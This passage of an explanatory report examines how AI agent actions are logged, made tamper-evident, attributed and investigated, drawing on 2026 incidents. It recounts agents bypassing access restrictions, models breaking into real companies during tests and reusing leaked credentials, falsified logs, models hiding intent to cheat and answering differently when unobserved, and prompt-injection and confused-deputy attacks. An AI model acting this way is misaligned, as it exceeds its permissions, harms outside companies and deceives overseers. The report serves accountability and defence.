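System prompts change too. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, as Ezell and colleagues recount. An examiner who had only the users' messages could not have explained the replies. Knowing the model version can be just as useful. An OpenAI update of 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and OpenAI suspected that a combination of changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had caused it. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to log what changed in each version.

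The record should include the exact request an agent sends to a tool and the exact reply. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an agent can pick the wrong tool, give the right tool the wrong details, or use the right tools in the wrong order, and that sometimes the tool itself is broken. The record also has to describe actions in terms an examiner can use. If an agent works through a web browser, a log entry may show only that it clicked at a certain point on the screen, when the examiner needs to know that the button there was labelled "approve".

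Refused actions are easy to leave out of a log because nothing happened, but an agent that is refused may try another way. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* reports that an OpenAI agent researching medicines spending met access restrictions on an Australian government portal, found a way around them and opened non-public files. A log of only the successful requests could make this look like an ordinary download. If the log also includes refusals, an examiner can see that the agent met a limit before it reached the files.

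Permissions need their own record because, over time, an agent's actual set-up can stop matching its written design. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the autonomy the designers intended from the autonomy an agent had at the time. In March, the bicycle company's design document would still have described an approval step that someone in IT had switched off a month earlier.

When agents start or instruct other agents, one agent's record may contain an order without showing where it came from. In the Hugging Face attack, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised. Each agent's log needs to name the agent that started it, so every agent needs an identifier. The log also needs to include messages the agent received from elsewhere. An examiner can then use timestamps to line up the logs, provided the clocks agree. If the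 bicycle company's mail server ran two minutes slow, for example, the false complaint would seem to have been sent before the agent planned it.

The model's written reasoning is also worth keeping, though its value as evidence depends partly on how the developer trained the model. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment at OpenAI in which researchers penalised a model for reasoning about how to cheat on its tasks. Strong pressure of this kind can teach a model to hide its intention to cheat while it continues to misbehave. A developer that trains its models to write respectable reasoning may therefore make that reasoning less reliable as evidence.

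The EchoLeak case shows what investigators lose without such a record. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Researchers found the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues had only the public notices to work from, so they could not tell whether the model had mistaken the attacker's text for a user's request or had identified it as malicious and complied anyway. Better labelling of incoming text might fix the first fault but would do little for the second.

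### Preserving evidence after a breach

An investigator may want more than logs. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) devotes one of its ten practices to collecting, retaining and analysing evidence. According to the National Law Review's summary, organisations should preserve the model's weights, intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), the environment in which the agent ran, network logs, and rejected actions and tool calls, as far as the investigation needs them. They should also keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs from which someone can reconstruct the agent's steps, tool calls and reasoning.

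The model's weights and the environment matter because a log records only a single run. With the same model in the same environment, an investigator can remove one instruction, repeat the run many times, and see how often the agent still misbehaves. Without the weights, the investigator may have to use a newer model that behaves differently.

Some of the agencies' other advice makes evidence harder to preserve. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning machines that the operator discards after one run. This limits what an agent can leave behind for later runs, but it also destroys the evidence on the machine. The operator therefore has to copy the logs to a place the agent cannot reach while the agent is still running. The agencies also advise keeping agents away from the monitoring system and its logs, and warn that a model's output may contain text designed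 to attack the monitor that reads it.

NIST's guide to log management has had no meaningful update in two decades, according to Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector*. MeriTalk reports that NIST may revise or supplement the guide to cover events in a model's life cycle and forensic evidence from AI systems.

### Making later changes detectable

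A company that keeps its own log can edit it. To make edits detectable, engineers use a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different string. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that give the same string. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 32-byte strings.

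In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers the entry and the hash before it. If E₁, E₂ and E₃ are three log entries and H is the hash function, the logging program computes:

- h₁ = H(E₁)
- h₂ = H(h₁ and E₂ joined together)
- h₃ = H(h₂ and E₃ joined together)

In the bicycle case, E₁ might be the manager's instruction to close the credit, E₂ the agent's note that a damage claim would be the quickest way to do so, and E₃ the email to the supplier. Someone later changes E₂ to "delivery note reports cracked brakes" to make the claim look honest. The hashes in the table are invented and shortened to four characters.

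| | Original log | E₂ changed, hashes left alone | E₂ changed, h₂ and h₃ recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 7c1e | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| h₂ | a94b | log has a94b, but the new text gives e31f | e31f |
| h₃ | 52d0 | 52d0 | 0b66 |
| Check within the log | passes | fails at entry 2 | passes |
| Check against an outsider's copy of h₃ (52d0) | passes | h₃ matches, but entry 2 has already failed | fails |

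If the forger changes only the text, anyone who recomputes the second hash sees that it does not match. If the forger also replaces that hash, a94b, with the new one, e31f, the hash of entry 3 no longer matches, because it was computed from a94b. So the forger has to recompute every hash from the changed entry to the end. This takes a computer almost no time, and the false log then passes every hash check.

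This forgery can be detected only if someone else holds a copy of the latest hash. If the company sent 52d0 to its insurer on the night of the complaint, the insurer can see that it does not match 0b66, the last hash in the forged log. The insurer cannot read any emails from the hash, so the company gives up little privacy by sharing it. The cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described linked timestamps of this kind in 1991, and from 1995 their company, Surety, printed a hash every week in the *New York Times*, where no customer or employee could change it.

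Hashes have to be lodged frequently, because the company can still rewrite or delete anything it logged after the last lodged hash. A weekly notice may be enough for contracts, but an AI agent can do a week's worth of damage in a few minutes. Its operator should therefore lodge a hash at least every few minutes, and before any irreversible action.

A hash chain is clumsy when an outsider wants to check one entry. If the supplier asked for proof that the complaint was in the log, the company would have to hand over the complaint, the hash before it and the full text of every later entry. A Merkle tree avoids this. The program hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until a single hash remains, called the root, which the company deposits with an outsider.

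To check one entry, the supplier hashes it, joins the result with the hash of its neighbour, hashes again, and repeats this up to the root. At each level the company supplies one hash, for the half of the pair that the supplier can't compute. The supplier can't read anything about the company's dealings with anyone else from these hashes. A log of eight entries has three levels, so the proof takes three hashes. A log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. To prove the first entry in a chain of the same length, the company would have to hand over the other 1,048,575 entries in full.

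Both methods prove that nobody has changed an entry since someone lodged the hash. They do not prove that the entry was true when the program wrote it or that the log is complete, so an examiner needs a second source to check both. If the agent's software had falsely recorded "delivery note reports cracked brakes", the chain would protect that entry like any other. An action that went through an unlogged channel would have no entry at all. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an agent may manipulate logs to hide what it has done, and investigators of the Hugging Face attack found falsified records.

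### Records the agent does not write

When the bicycle company's agent sends an email, the mail server makes its own entry. The agent has no part in writing that entry, so a match between the two records is much stronger evidence than the agent's log alone. If an email appears only in the agent's log, either the sending failed or the entry is false. If it appears only in the server's records, either somebody else used the account or the agent had a way of sending mail that its operator did not know about.

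The receiving system can also log results that the agent's operator cannot see. Chan and colleagues expected the operator's logs to better show how a tool affects an agent, and the tool provider's logs to better show the tool's effects. The US agencies' practices list four layers to monitor: the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network. TechRadar points out that they omit the systems that check identities and issue access tokens, although a deployed agent does most of its work through them.

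Legal Reader's *Before a Legal AI Agent Files Anything, Require an Action Receipt* proposes that the system that accepts an action should issue a receipt. The receipt would record who authorised the action, which agent took it, the data the agent used, the permission that applied, and the result. It would also list the pending jobs that the system cancelled when the authorisation ended. In the article's example, a lawyer closes a session with an agent, but a notification the agent had already queued then goes out with the wrong client's file. Someone reading the chat history would think the work was over.

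Infosecurity Magazine similarly calls for a separate layer of software to decide whether an action is allowed, so that nobody has to rely on the model's own reasoning about what it may do. This layer should also record the decision, the version of the rules it applied and any human approval.

A receiving system can still misidentify who is behind a request. TechInformed describes a case from the May 2026 joint guidance called the "confused deputy", in which someone with few permissions manipulates a trusted agent into doing what they could not do themselves. The request arrives under the agent's identity, so the audit log looks legitimate, and an examiner has to check the agent's inputs to find the manipulation. The receiving system's log and the agent's log therefore need a common reference, such as the mail server's message number copied into the agent's log. Without one, nobody can reliably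 match the records when there are thousands of entries.

### Flight recorders and the Consolidated Audit Trail

Aviation solved an earlier version of this problem. An airliner carries a flight data recorder, which stores measurements such as altitude, speed and the position of the controls, and a cockpit voice recorder. Both are built to survive a violent impact, an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C, and deep water. Regulators specify which measurements must be recorded, at least 88 on large US airliners built since August 2002, so investigators know what data to expect from any airline. The recorders start automatically, and the crew cannot edit the recordings.

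Even so, a flight crew may be able to stop a recorder. The voice recorder on SilkAir Flight 185 stopped minutes before the aircraft crashed in Indonesia in 1997. US investigators thought that someone had probably pulled its circuit breaker, while the Indonesian inquiry did not determine the cause of the crash. An AI agent with administrator's rights on the machine that holds its logs could stop the logging much more easily.

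In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka applied the idea to robots, proposing that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor readings and relevant data about the machine's internal state. They argued that investigators would need this record to discover how and why a robot had caused an accident, and so establish who was responsible. Their proposal predates today's language-model agents, but nine years later Amazon repeats in its slides the central demand that the machine carry its own recorder from the start.

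The comparison with aircraft fails in two ways. First, engineers know in advance what an altitude reading means, whereas much of an agent's record is ordinary language, and the agent may use a tool next month that does not exist today. A fixed list of fields will cover the model version and the time but not everything that turns out to matter. Second, a flight data recorder needs to keep only about the last 25 hours because people notice a crash immediately. Several of the breaches of 2026 went unnoticed for months, so agents' records need to be kept for longer.

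Even in aviation, recorders that soon overwrite old data can lose evidence. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet, which then landed safely. Its voice recorder held only two hours of audio and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the sounds of the emergency.

Finance is a closer comparison for actions that pass through several companies. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The two federal market regulators did not publish their full account until 30 September. Orders had passed through many brokers and exchanges, and investigators had to collect and match the separate records each one kept.

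In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database of orders in US shares and options. Brokers and exchanges report each stage of an order by the following morning, from its origin through any changes or cancellation to the final trade. Common identifiers link the stages, and most firms must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. An equivalent for AI agents would link the logs of the operator, the developer and the receiving system in the same way.

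A similar system for AI agents would be slow to build. Firms began reporting to the Audit Trail only in 2020, ten years after the crash, and the last phase took until 2024. It took this long even though the SEC had the power to compel everyone involved and an order to buy shares looks much the same at every broker. No regulator has such power over all the websites an agent might visit, and agents do far more kinds of things than traders do. The database also drew complaints about its cost and the risk of storing so much personal information in one place. In 2025 the SEC dropped the requirement to report individual investors' names, addresses and years of birth.

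### Storage, privacy and trade secrets

The amount of storage a log needs depends heavily on its design. An agent's program usually resends the whole history to the model at every step. If each of 200 steps adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), a log that copies every input in full will hold about 20 million tokens, or roughly 80 megabytes of English text. A log that stores each piece of text once and lists which pieces went into each input needs about a hundredth of that. Without the list, nobody could tell what the program had cut from the history.

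CISA's August 2026 logging guidance for federal agencies sorts records into three groups: those that staff must be able to search immediately, those that can go to cheaper storage, and those that need unalterable storage because they may serve as evidence. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) reports a further warning that data reduced to summaries may be useless in an investigation. Deleting the original record of a run after a model has summarised it therefore saves storage at the risk of leaving investigators without usable evidence. The guidance treats the output of AI tools that analyse logs as derived data, not as an authoritative record of events.

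Privacy is a harder problem than storage. An agent that handles someone's email, shopping and bank account leaves a detailed record of that person's life. Chan and colleagues worried that operators or governments could use such logs for surveillance, since it is easier to watch one company's servers than millions of people. They suggested limiting how much of the log a person may see and in what form. Most purposes would require only totals, some would require records without names, and only an investigator who can show a need would see identifiable records. Some business customers avoid the privacy problem by paying for services that keep no logs. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, and would restrict such contracts to customers who meet strict criteria.

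A court can demand the records a company keeps. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*. The ongoing requirement ended that September, but for months OpenAI stored deleted conversations from many people who had nothing to do with the case.

Logs contain trade secrets too, such as the system prompt and the code around the model. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could attack a company's agent just to trigger a compulsory report and read the secrets in it. They propose separating the evidence a company keeps from what it discloses, and using broad categories instead of free text in public reports. They also list the access tokens an agent used among the things to document. A company should be careful here, because anyone who stole a log containing working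 tokens could use them. Recording an identifier for each token, together with its permissions, gives an investigator nearly as much information.

Staff also have reasons to object. The record used to clear the packer at the bicycle supplier also contains the manager's exact words, the time he typed them, and colleagues' messages that happened to be in the mailbox. An employer could use it to see who works slowly or complains about the boss. Employees who expect this will give their instructions by telephone, and the log will lose the entries that explain what the agent was told.

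Airline pilots raised similar objections to recorders in the cockpit. US law now forbids the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, from publicly releasing cockpit voice recordings, though it may publish a transcript of the relevant parts. A company could similarly let staff open the full log only to examine a suspected breach, and have someone outside the line of management record who opened it.

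### How long to keep it

| Rule or practice | Records | Period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | automatic logs of high-risk systems | at least six months |
| US federal agencies since May 2026 | security logs | six months searchable, 12 months retrievable |
| US federal agencies under the 2021 rule | priority security logs | 12 months in active storage, 18 months in "cold" storage |
| Anthropic's default as of 2025 | users' inputs and the model's outputs | 30 days, or up to two years after a detected violation |
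| IBM's advice | security logs | at least 90 days |

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the European requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Pustozerova and colleagues note that even then, the Act will not specify any fields for tool calls, memory or delegation. Mondaq explains that the White House budget office shortened the American periods because it considered unlimited collection unaffordable and unworkable.

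The delays of 2026 are a rough test of these periods. Six months of logs would have covered the Philadelphia tip, the Australian portal and the Gemini breaches, which all came to light within about four months. They would not have covered Anthropic's January break-in, which the company found in August. Twelve months of logs would have covered that case, but not the 19 visa applications of August 2025, which became public more than a year later. Anthropic could report those only because it had kept the evidence for more than 12 months.

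Those applications came from tests, which suggests that test records should be kept longer than others. Test transcripts usually contain no details of customers' private lives, so the main argument for deleting them early is weak, and they are comparatively likely to reveal a serious breach. For agents in ordinary use, Ezell and colleagues propose a default retention period that the company extends when an investigation begins, with longer periods from the start for agents that handle money or have access to users' accounts. An extension helps only if someone suspects a problem before the default period ends. The bicycle shops' stock count took three weeks, so a log kept for 30 days would have lasted about nine days beyond it.

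Companies can also delete different parts of the record at different times. The receipt for a consequential action, which records the time, agent, permission and result, takes up little space and reveals much less than the emails behind it. A company might keep receipts for several years and the full text for one year, unless there is a case for erasing old records of people's mistakes sooner.

A tamper-evident log can allow for deletion if the engineers plan for it from the start. Each link in the chain should cover a hash of the entry's text instead of the text itself. The company can then delete the text and keep the hash, and the rest of the chain still passes every check. Someone could still recover a short entry by guessing texts such as "refund approved" and comparing hashes until one matched. To prevent this, the program should add a long random number to each text before hashing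 it, and delete that number along with the text.

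## Attribution: who did it, and who must answer for it

People can disagree about who did something even when the log is complete and unaltered, because "Who did it?" combines four questions: which process acted, on whose authority, what caused it to act that way, and who must answer for the result. Someone who confuses these questions may treat proof that an agent sent a request as proof that its developer is to blame.

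### One deletion, four questions

Suppose the bicycle shops also service 60 bicycles for a courier firm and store the repair histories, which the firm needs for its insurance. The firm has two branches, each with its own account under the same name. One morning a manager asks an agent, A-17, to merge duplicate accounts. A-17 starts a second agent, A-18, to clear away the leftovers, and A-18 deletes one branch's history. The company's combined logs contain these entries:

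| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:04 | agent program | manager to A-17: "Merge duplicate customer accounts" |
| 09:00:05 | permission system | company lets A-17 read, merge and delete accounts, and pass these rights on |
| 09:06:40 | agent program | A-17 starts A-18: "Delete the accounts on this list" |
| 09:06:41 | permission system | A-17 passes the right to delete accounts to A-18 |
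| 09:07:12 | agent program | A-18 receives the list, with names and account numbers but no addresses |
| 09:07:15 | database | A-18 deletes account 2209 |

The database entry shows that agent A-18 deleted the account. The two permission entries show that A-18 got its authority from A-17, which got it from the company, so the software permitted the deletion. But the manager had asked for a merge, which would have kept both histories. A log of permissions alone would make the deletion look approved, even though nobody had asked for it.

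The entry at 09:07:12 suggests that A-18 deleted the account because it had no addresses to show that the two accounts belonged to different branches. An examiner can test this by running A-18 again, 20 times with the addresses and 20 times without. If A-18 keeps the account only when it has the addresses, the missing addresses explain the deletion. If it deletes the account either way, the examiner should look at A-17's instruction, which turned a merge into a deletion, or at how the developer trained the model.

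The log supplies the facts, but who must answer for what happened depends on contracts, laws and job descriptions. The courier firm can hold the shops to their contract whatever the agents did. The shops may have a complaint against the developer if it advertised that its agents check before deleting. Whoever gave A-17 permission to delete accounts for a merging job may have to explain that decision to the company.

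### Agent identifiers and chains of authority

The database could distinguish A-18 from A-17 because each had its own agent identifier, a label that shows which agent is behind a request. Chan and colleagues suggest that an identifier could be as simple as an extra line in the request's header. It could link to an "agent card", a file describing the underlying model, the agent's permissions, and the user, developer and operator. A regulator who received complaints about a scam could use the identifier to find the card and ask the operator to investigate or shut the agent down.

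Anyone can type a false label, so the receiving service needs proof that a label is genuine, which a digital signature can provide. The company creates two linked keys for each agent, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The program around the model signs each request with the private key. The database uses the public key to check that the signature matches and that nobody has altered the request. The program should never show the private key to the model, which could leak it.

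Signatures can also prove a chain of authority. The company signs a grant that contains A-17's public key, a list of permitted actions and an expiry time. When A-17 starts A-18, A-17's program signs a second grant for A-18 and attaches the first. The database receives both grants with the deletion request and checks that the signatures are valid, that A-18's permissions are no wider than A-17's, and that neither grant has expired. If A-17 had tried to give A-18 permission to issue refunds, which A-17 did not have, the check would have failed.

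Parts of this system already exist. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, lets an access token name a user, the software acting for that user, and any earlier actors in the chain of delegation. The standard requires services to ignore the earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request, but an investigator can still read them.

Shared credentials make identifiers unreliable. If both agents log in with the manager's password, the database records the manager's name for what the software did. If an agent uses credentials it found, the records can point to the wrong company. During a test at the UK's AI Security Institute in July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub that another lab's agent had left in public, according to a post by OpenAI (2026). Anyone who traced that token would have reached the other lab's agent. Services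 can prevent this by accepting a token only from a sender that also has its holder's private key.

An outsider may see only an internet address, which identifies a connection and often leads to a rented machine in a data centre. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but the public did not know whose agents were involved until OpenAI said on 21 July that they were its own (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

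An agent that leaves its test environment by an unplanned route may not carry an identifier. Its operator could still send all outgoing traffic through a published range of IP addresses, as search engines do for the programs that index the web. A victim could then check the address in its log against that range. This would not help if the agent took over someone else's machine and worked from there, or if a person ran a downloadable model on their own hardware and left the identifier out.

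Identifiers also pose a privacy risk, since a label that every website can read would let websites track a user from one site to another. It is better if only the operator can link the label to a person.

GovAI's September brief recommends requiring more reliable agent attribution. To work in cases like those of 2026, the requirement would have to give sub-agents their own identities and cover test runs as well as products on sale.

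### Developer and evaluator: the Meta and Google cases

On 5 August 2026, Meta said that one of its models had broken into another company's service during a test run by Irregular, the contractor also involved in Anthropic's cases. Nobody disputed that the model had done it. Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, identify the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and report that Meta learned of the breach from Irregular. They quote Meta's spokesman, who attributed the model's internet access to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Irregular replied that this was the same fault Anthropic had already disclosed, and that the case involved no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action".

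Both statements may be accurate, but they are incomplete. A misconfiguration explains how the model got online, but not why it then exploited a security flaw in another company's system. The lack of sophistication also matters little to that company. According to a report by The Information cited in The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, the model had also altered the company's internal environment.

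Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May, also during Irregular's tests. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* explains that the model's target was a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In one run the model guessed a password and entered the real company's service. In two others it searched for the name online, found other companies' login details in public repositories, and used them. Google told the three companies, but confirmed the breaches publicly only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them.

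Google said that Gemini had stopped each time it realised it was in a real system, and concluded that the model was not misaligned. Heather Adkins, Google's head of security engineering, said the model had believed the sites were part of the test, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Her explanation is plausible for the company with the matching name, but less so for the two whose credentials merely turned up in a search. Google has not published the transcripts that would let outsiders check.

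Stopping is also weaker evidence of good training than it appears. One of Anthropic's models stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but when Anthropic reran it from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs. Google would need similar reruns to show that Gemini's restraint was more than luck.

The companies' responsibilities become clearer when the test is broken down into the choices behind it.

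| Choice | Who could make it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the fictional target | Irregular | it matched a real company's name in several tests |
| Internet connection | Irregular, with checks by the developer | it was open |
| Instructions on scope | developer and evaluator | Anthropic's prompts ruled out internet access but did not say which systems were in scope |
| How the model responds to signs that a target is real | developer, through training | some runs stopped and others continued |
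| Monitoring of the runs | either | Irregular told the developers of the fault in late July, about two months after Gemini's breaches |

Irregular's account of the matching name leaves unclear how much the company is to blame. Irregular attributed the match to "human oversight", said the real domain was little known, and warned that someone can register a matching domain after a test has been designed. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, pointed out that these are three different explanations: a faulty process, an unavoidable limitation and an accident of timing. If the process was faulty, Irregular should have caught the name, but under the other two explanations perhaps it could not have. In its post, Irregular also named nobody in charge of the corrections.

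After its own breach with Irregular, OpenAI said it would review how it and its testers agree on scope, isolation, credential handling, monitoring and when to stop a test. A written agreement would name who is responsible for each of these. It should also name which company will explain a breach to outsiders, since the injured company never saw the contract and cannot tell which of the two to question.

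### The responsibility gap

In the Irregular cases, each side could point to a choice the other had made. The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a more radical possibility in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), that nobody is responsible for some of the things a learning machine does. His argument can be set out like this:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if that person had control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to act otherwise.
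2. Nobody has such control over a learning system, because it acts on patterns it acquired in training, which its makers did not write and cannot fully predict.
3. So nobody is responsible for what it does.

Matthias thought that society would have to either give up such machines or accept that responsibility would sometimes fall on nobody.

Responsibility requires control only in a broad sense that includes control over risk. A driver who parks on a hill without the handbrake cannot control the car once it rolls, but is responsible for the damage because the driver controlled the risk. Companies are in a similar position with complex products. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, note that investigators in aviation and pharmaceuticals can rarely trace a failure completely, but people are still responsible for the decisions they made in design, deployment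 and governance.

If control over the risk counts as control, someone usually controls a learning system. The developer decides what to train the model for and when it is ready. The operator decides which permissions and connections it gets, and either company can monitor it and stop it. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

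Developers can also predict more than the argument implies. Anthropic built a simulated version of the PyPI case and found that Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. These rates may not carry over to the real internet. Still, a company that knows them cannot call the next such breach unforeseeable, even though it does not know which run will go wrong. Car manufacturers can likewise foresee brake failures without knowing which brakes will fail.

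Anthropic's tests before release did not detect misalignment this severe. When a careful developer is the first to meet a new kind of failure, there may be nobody to blame. But someone can still have to explain the failure and put it right, just as the keeper of a dangerous animal must often pay for the harm it does even if the keeper was not careless. Developers also can't use novelty as an excuse for long, because once one company has published such a failure, every other developer can test for it.

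### Many hands and the nearest human

Attribution is often difficult because many people contributed to the outcome. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in a 1980 paper on public officials. He argued that officials should each answer for what they contributed, knowingly or through negligent ignorance. He rejected both blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole.

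Helen Nissenbaum examined the problem in software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Programming errors, missing hardware safeguards and poor handling of early complaints all contributed. Nissenbaum also described how people avoid answering for harm by treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, or selling software while disclaiming liability for it.

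Logs make Thompson's approach more practical, because signed permissions and dated changes show who contributed what. In the courier case, the logs would show who allowed A-17 to delete accounts. They also weaken the excuse behind the responsibility gap, since an old entry may prove that someone had received a warning. But a list of contributors can dilute responsibility. If 30 people signed off on a release, each can point to the other 29. A company can avoid this by naming one owner for each decision in advance.

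A log can worsen another kind of unfairness, in which the nearest human takes the blame and the technology and its makers are protected. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious errors, but the automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, which they suddenly had to do in an emergency.

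Suppose the bicycle company now requires a manager to approve every deletion, and the manager gets 400 requests a day. The log will read "approved by manager, 09:07:14", which looks like a considered decision. The company probably decided at a meeting months earlier to give one person 400 approvals a day, and the agent's log has no entry for that decision. To judge the manager fairly, an examiner needs to know what the screen displayed, how long it was open, and how many other requests were waiting. The company should also keep records of how it designed the approval process and who was responsible for the workload.

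### Intent in computer-crime law

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or exceeded the access they had. Fischer and Presta write that when an AI system acts by itself, no one can clearly identify who is responsible.

The law is hard to apply to these cases because it requires that a person acted with intent. Nobody at Google or Irregular appears to have wanted Gemini to enter a real company's systems; they wanted it to attack a fictional company. The law does not treat a model as a person who can commit a crime, whatever the model's aims were. Companies can be criminally liable for what their employees intend, but an AI agent is not an employee. Showing that someone was careless would not be enough either, because the Act's provision on reckless damage still requires intentional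 access.

If an operator tells an agent to break into a competitor's network, the law fits much better, because the operator has the intent and the agent is the tool. Knowledge also matters. Irregular told the developers about the faulty environment in late July, so a company that ran the same test again without closing the connection would find it much harder to claim that a break-in was an accident.

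Someone can still be responsible when there is no criminal. Killoran and Park point out that civil law already divides responsibility among several parties, since product liability can apply to developers, negligence to the organisations that deploy a system, and contributory negligence to users. None of these requires proof that anyone intended a break-in. It is uncertain how courts would apply them to the 2026 cases. The Record's article on Irregular found it unclear whether any authority had opened an investigation or any victim was considering legal action.

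### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Even if a model's intent is legally irrelevant, investigators want to know why it acted, because the answer affects the repair. A model that attacks a real company because it believes the company is fictional needs clearer information, but one that suspects the company is real and attacks anyway needs different training.

Anthropic based its first explanation of the July cases on its models' written reasoning, which often described the real internet as a simulation. When it revised that explanation in September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's stated beliefs. Its main concern was the PyPI case.

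Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the run, one at a time and without the surrounding history, and asked whether each came from a real system. The copies judged 79 per cent to be real. In the original run, the model had clearly treated new evidence as real in only three cases, about 1 per cent of its actions. So the model could recognise the evidence, but during the task it explained it away or ignored the question of whether it was real.

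The researchers then tested whether the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation had driven its behaviour. They went back to the point just before it committed to the upload, added evidence that the internet was real, and let it continue. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent. Weakening the belief did not make the attack less common, which suggests that the belief was not the main reason for it.

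One result suggests the opposite. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. It had gone ahead when it was unsure whether the host was live. Lawyers would call that recklessness in a person, because the person would have known of a serious risk and taken it anyway.

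In another case, the same method supported the model's stated reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so its mistaken assumption about permission seems to have affected what it did.

Asking the model afterwards is less reliable. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13 per cent of its ordinary answers, but in 27 per cent when researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read. Its answers also varied with the wording of the question. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, and found hints of doubt missing from the model's written output. It treats these results as weak because the tools can produce false descriptions.

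A model's written reasoning is good evidence of what information it had and which options it considered, but poor evidence of motive until someone has changed the supposed reason and checked whether the behaviour changes too. The same caution applies to automated monitoring. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the PyPI case because it accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated.

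### What people's blame can reveal

People harmed by an AI system often blame the system itself. Critics usually call this scapegoating, since it draws attention away from the people who built and deployed it. Killoran and Park agree that an AI system cannot be morally responsible, but they propose using the blame to help diagnose what failed.

They distinguish three kinds of complaint. "I don't know how it works" suggests that the system is too opaque. "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests that the organisation has taken too much authority away from people. "It should never allow that to happen" suggests that the system has crossed a moral boundary, so a technical repair may not be enough.

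In a lawsuit against the US insurer UnitedHealth, patients' families allege that the company used an algorithm called nH Predict to deny necessary care despite a known error rate of 90 per cent. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every coverage decision. If a complaint alleged that nobody could overrule the algorithm, investigators could check how often reviewers departed from its recommendations and what happened to those who did.

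The proposal comes from an opinion article, and its three categories still need testing against cases whose cause investigators have established. Blame also depends on what people notice. Two of the companies that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing, so they had nothing to complain about. A complaint is therefore most useful for deciding which records to read first. If the courier firm says that nobody at the bicycle shops could stop the deletion, an examiner should start with the approval settings and the people who chose them.

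## Investigating an incident: the Hugging Face case

An investigation uses records to reconstruct a particular event and its causes, so that someone can judge the conduct and prevent a repetition. Monitoring, by contrast, is continuous and looks for signs of trouble before anyone suspects a particular run. An audit checks an organisation's practices against a standard, whether or not anything has gone wrong. A prosecution tries to prove that a person or company broke a law.

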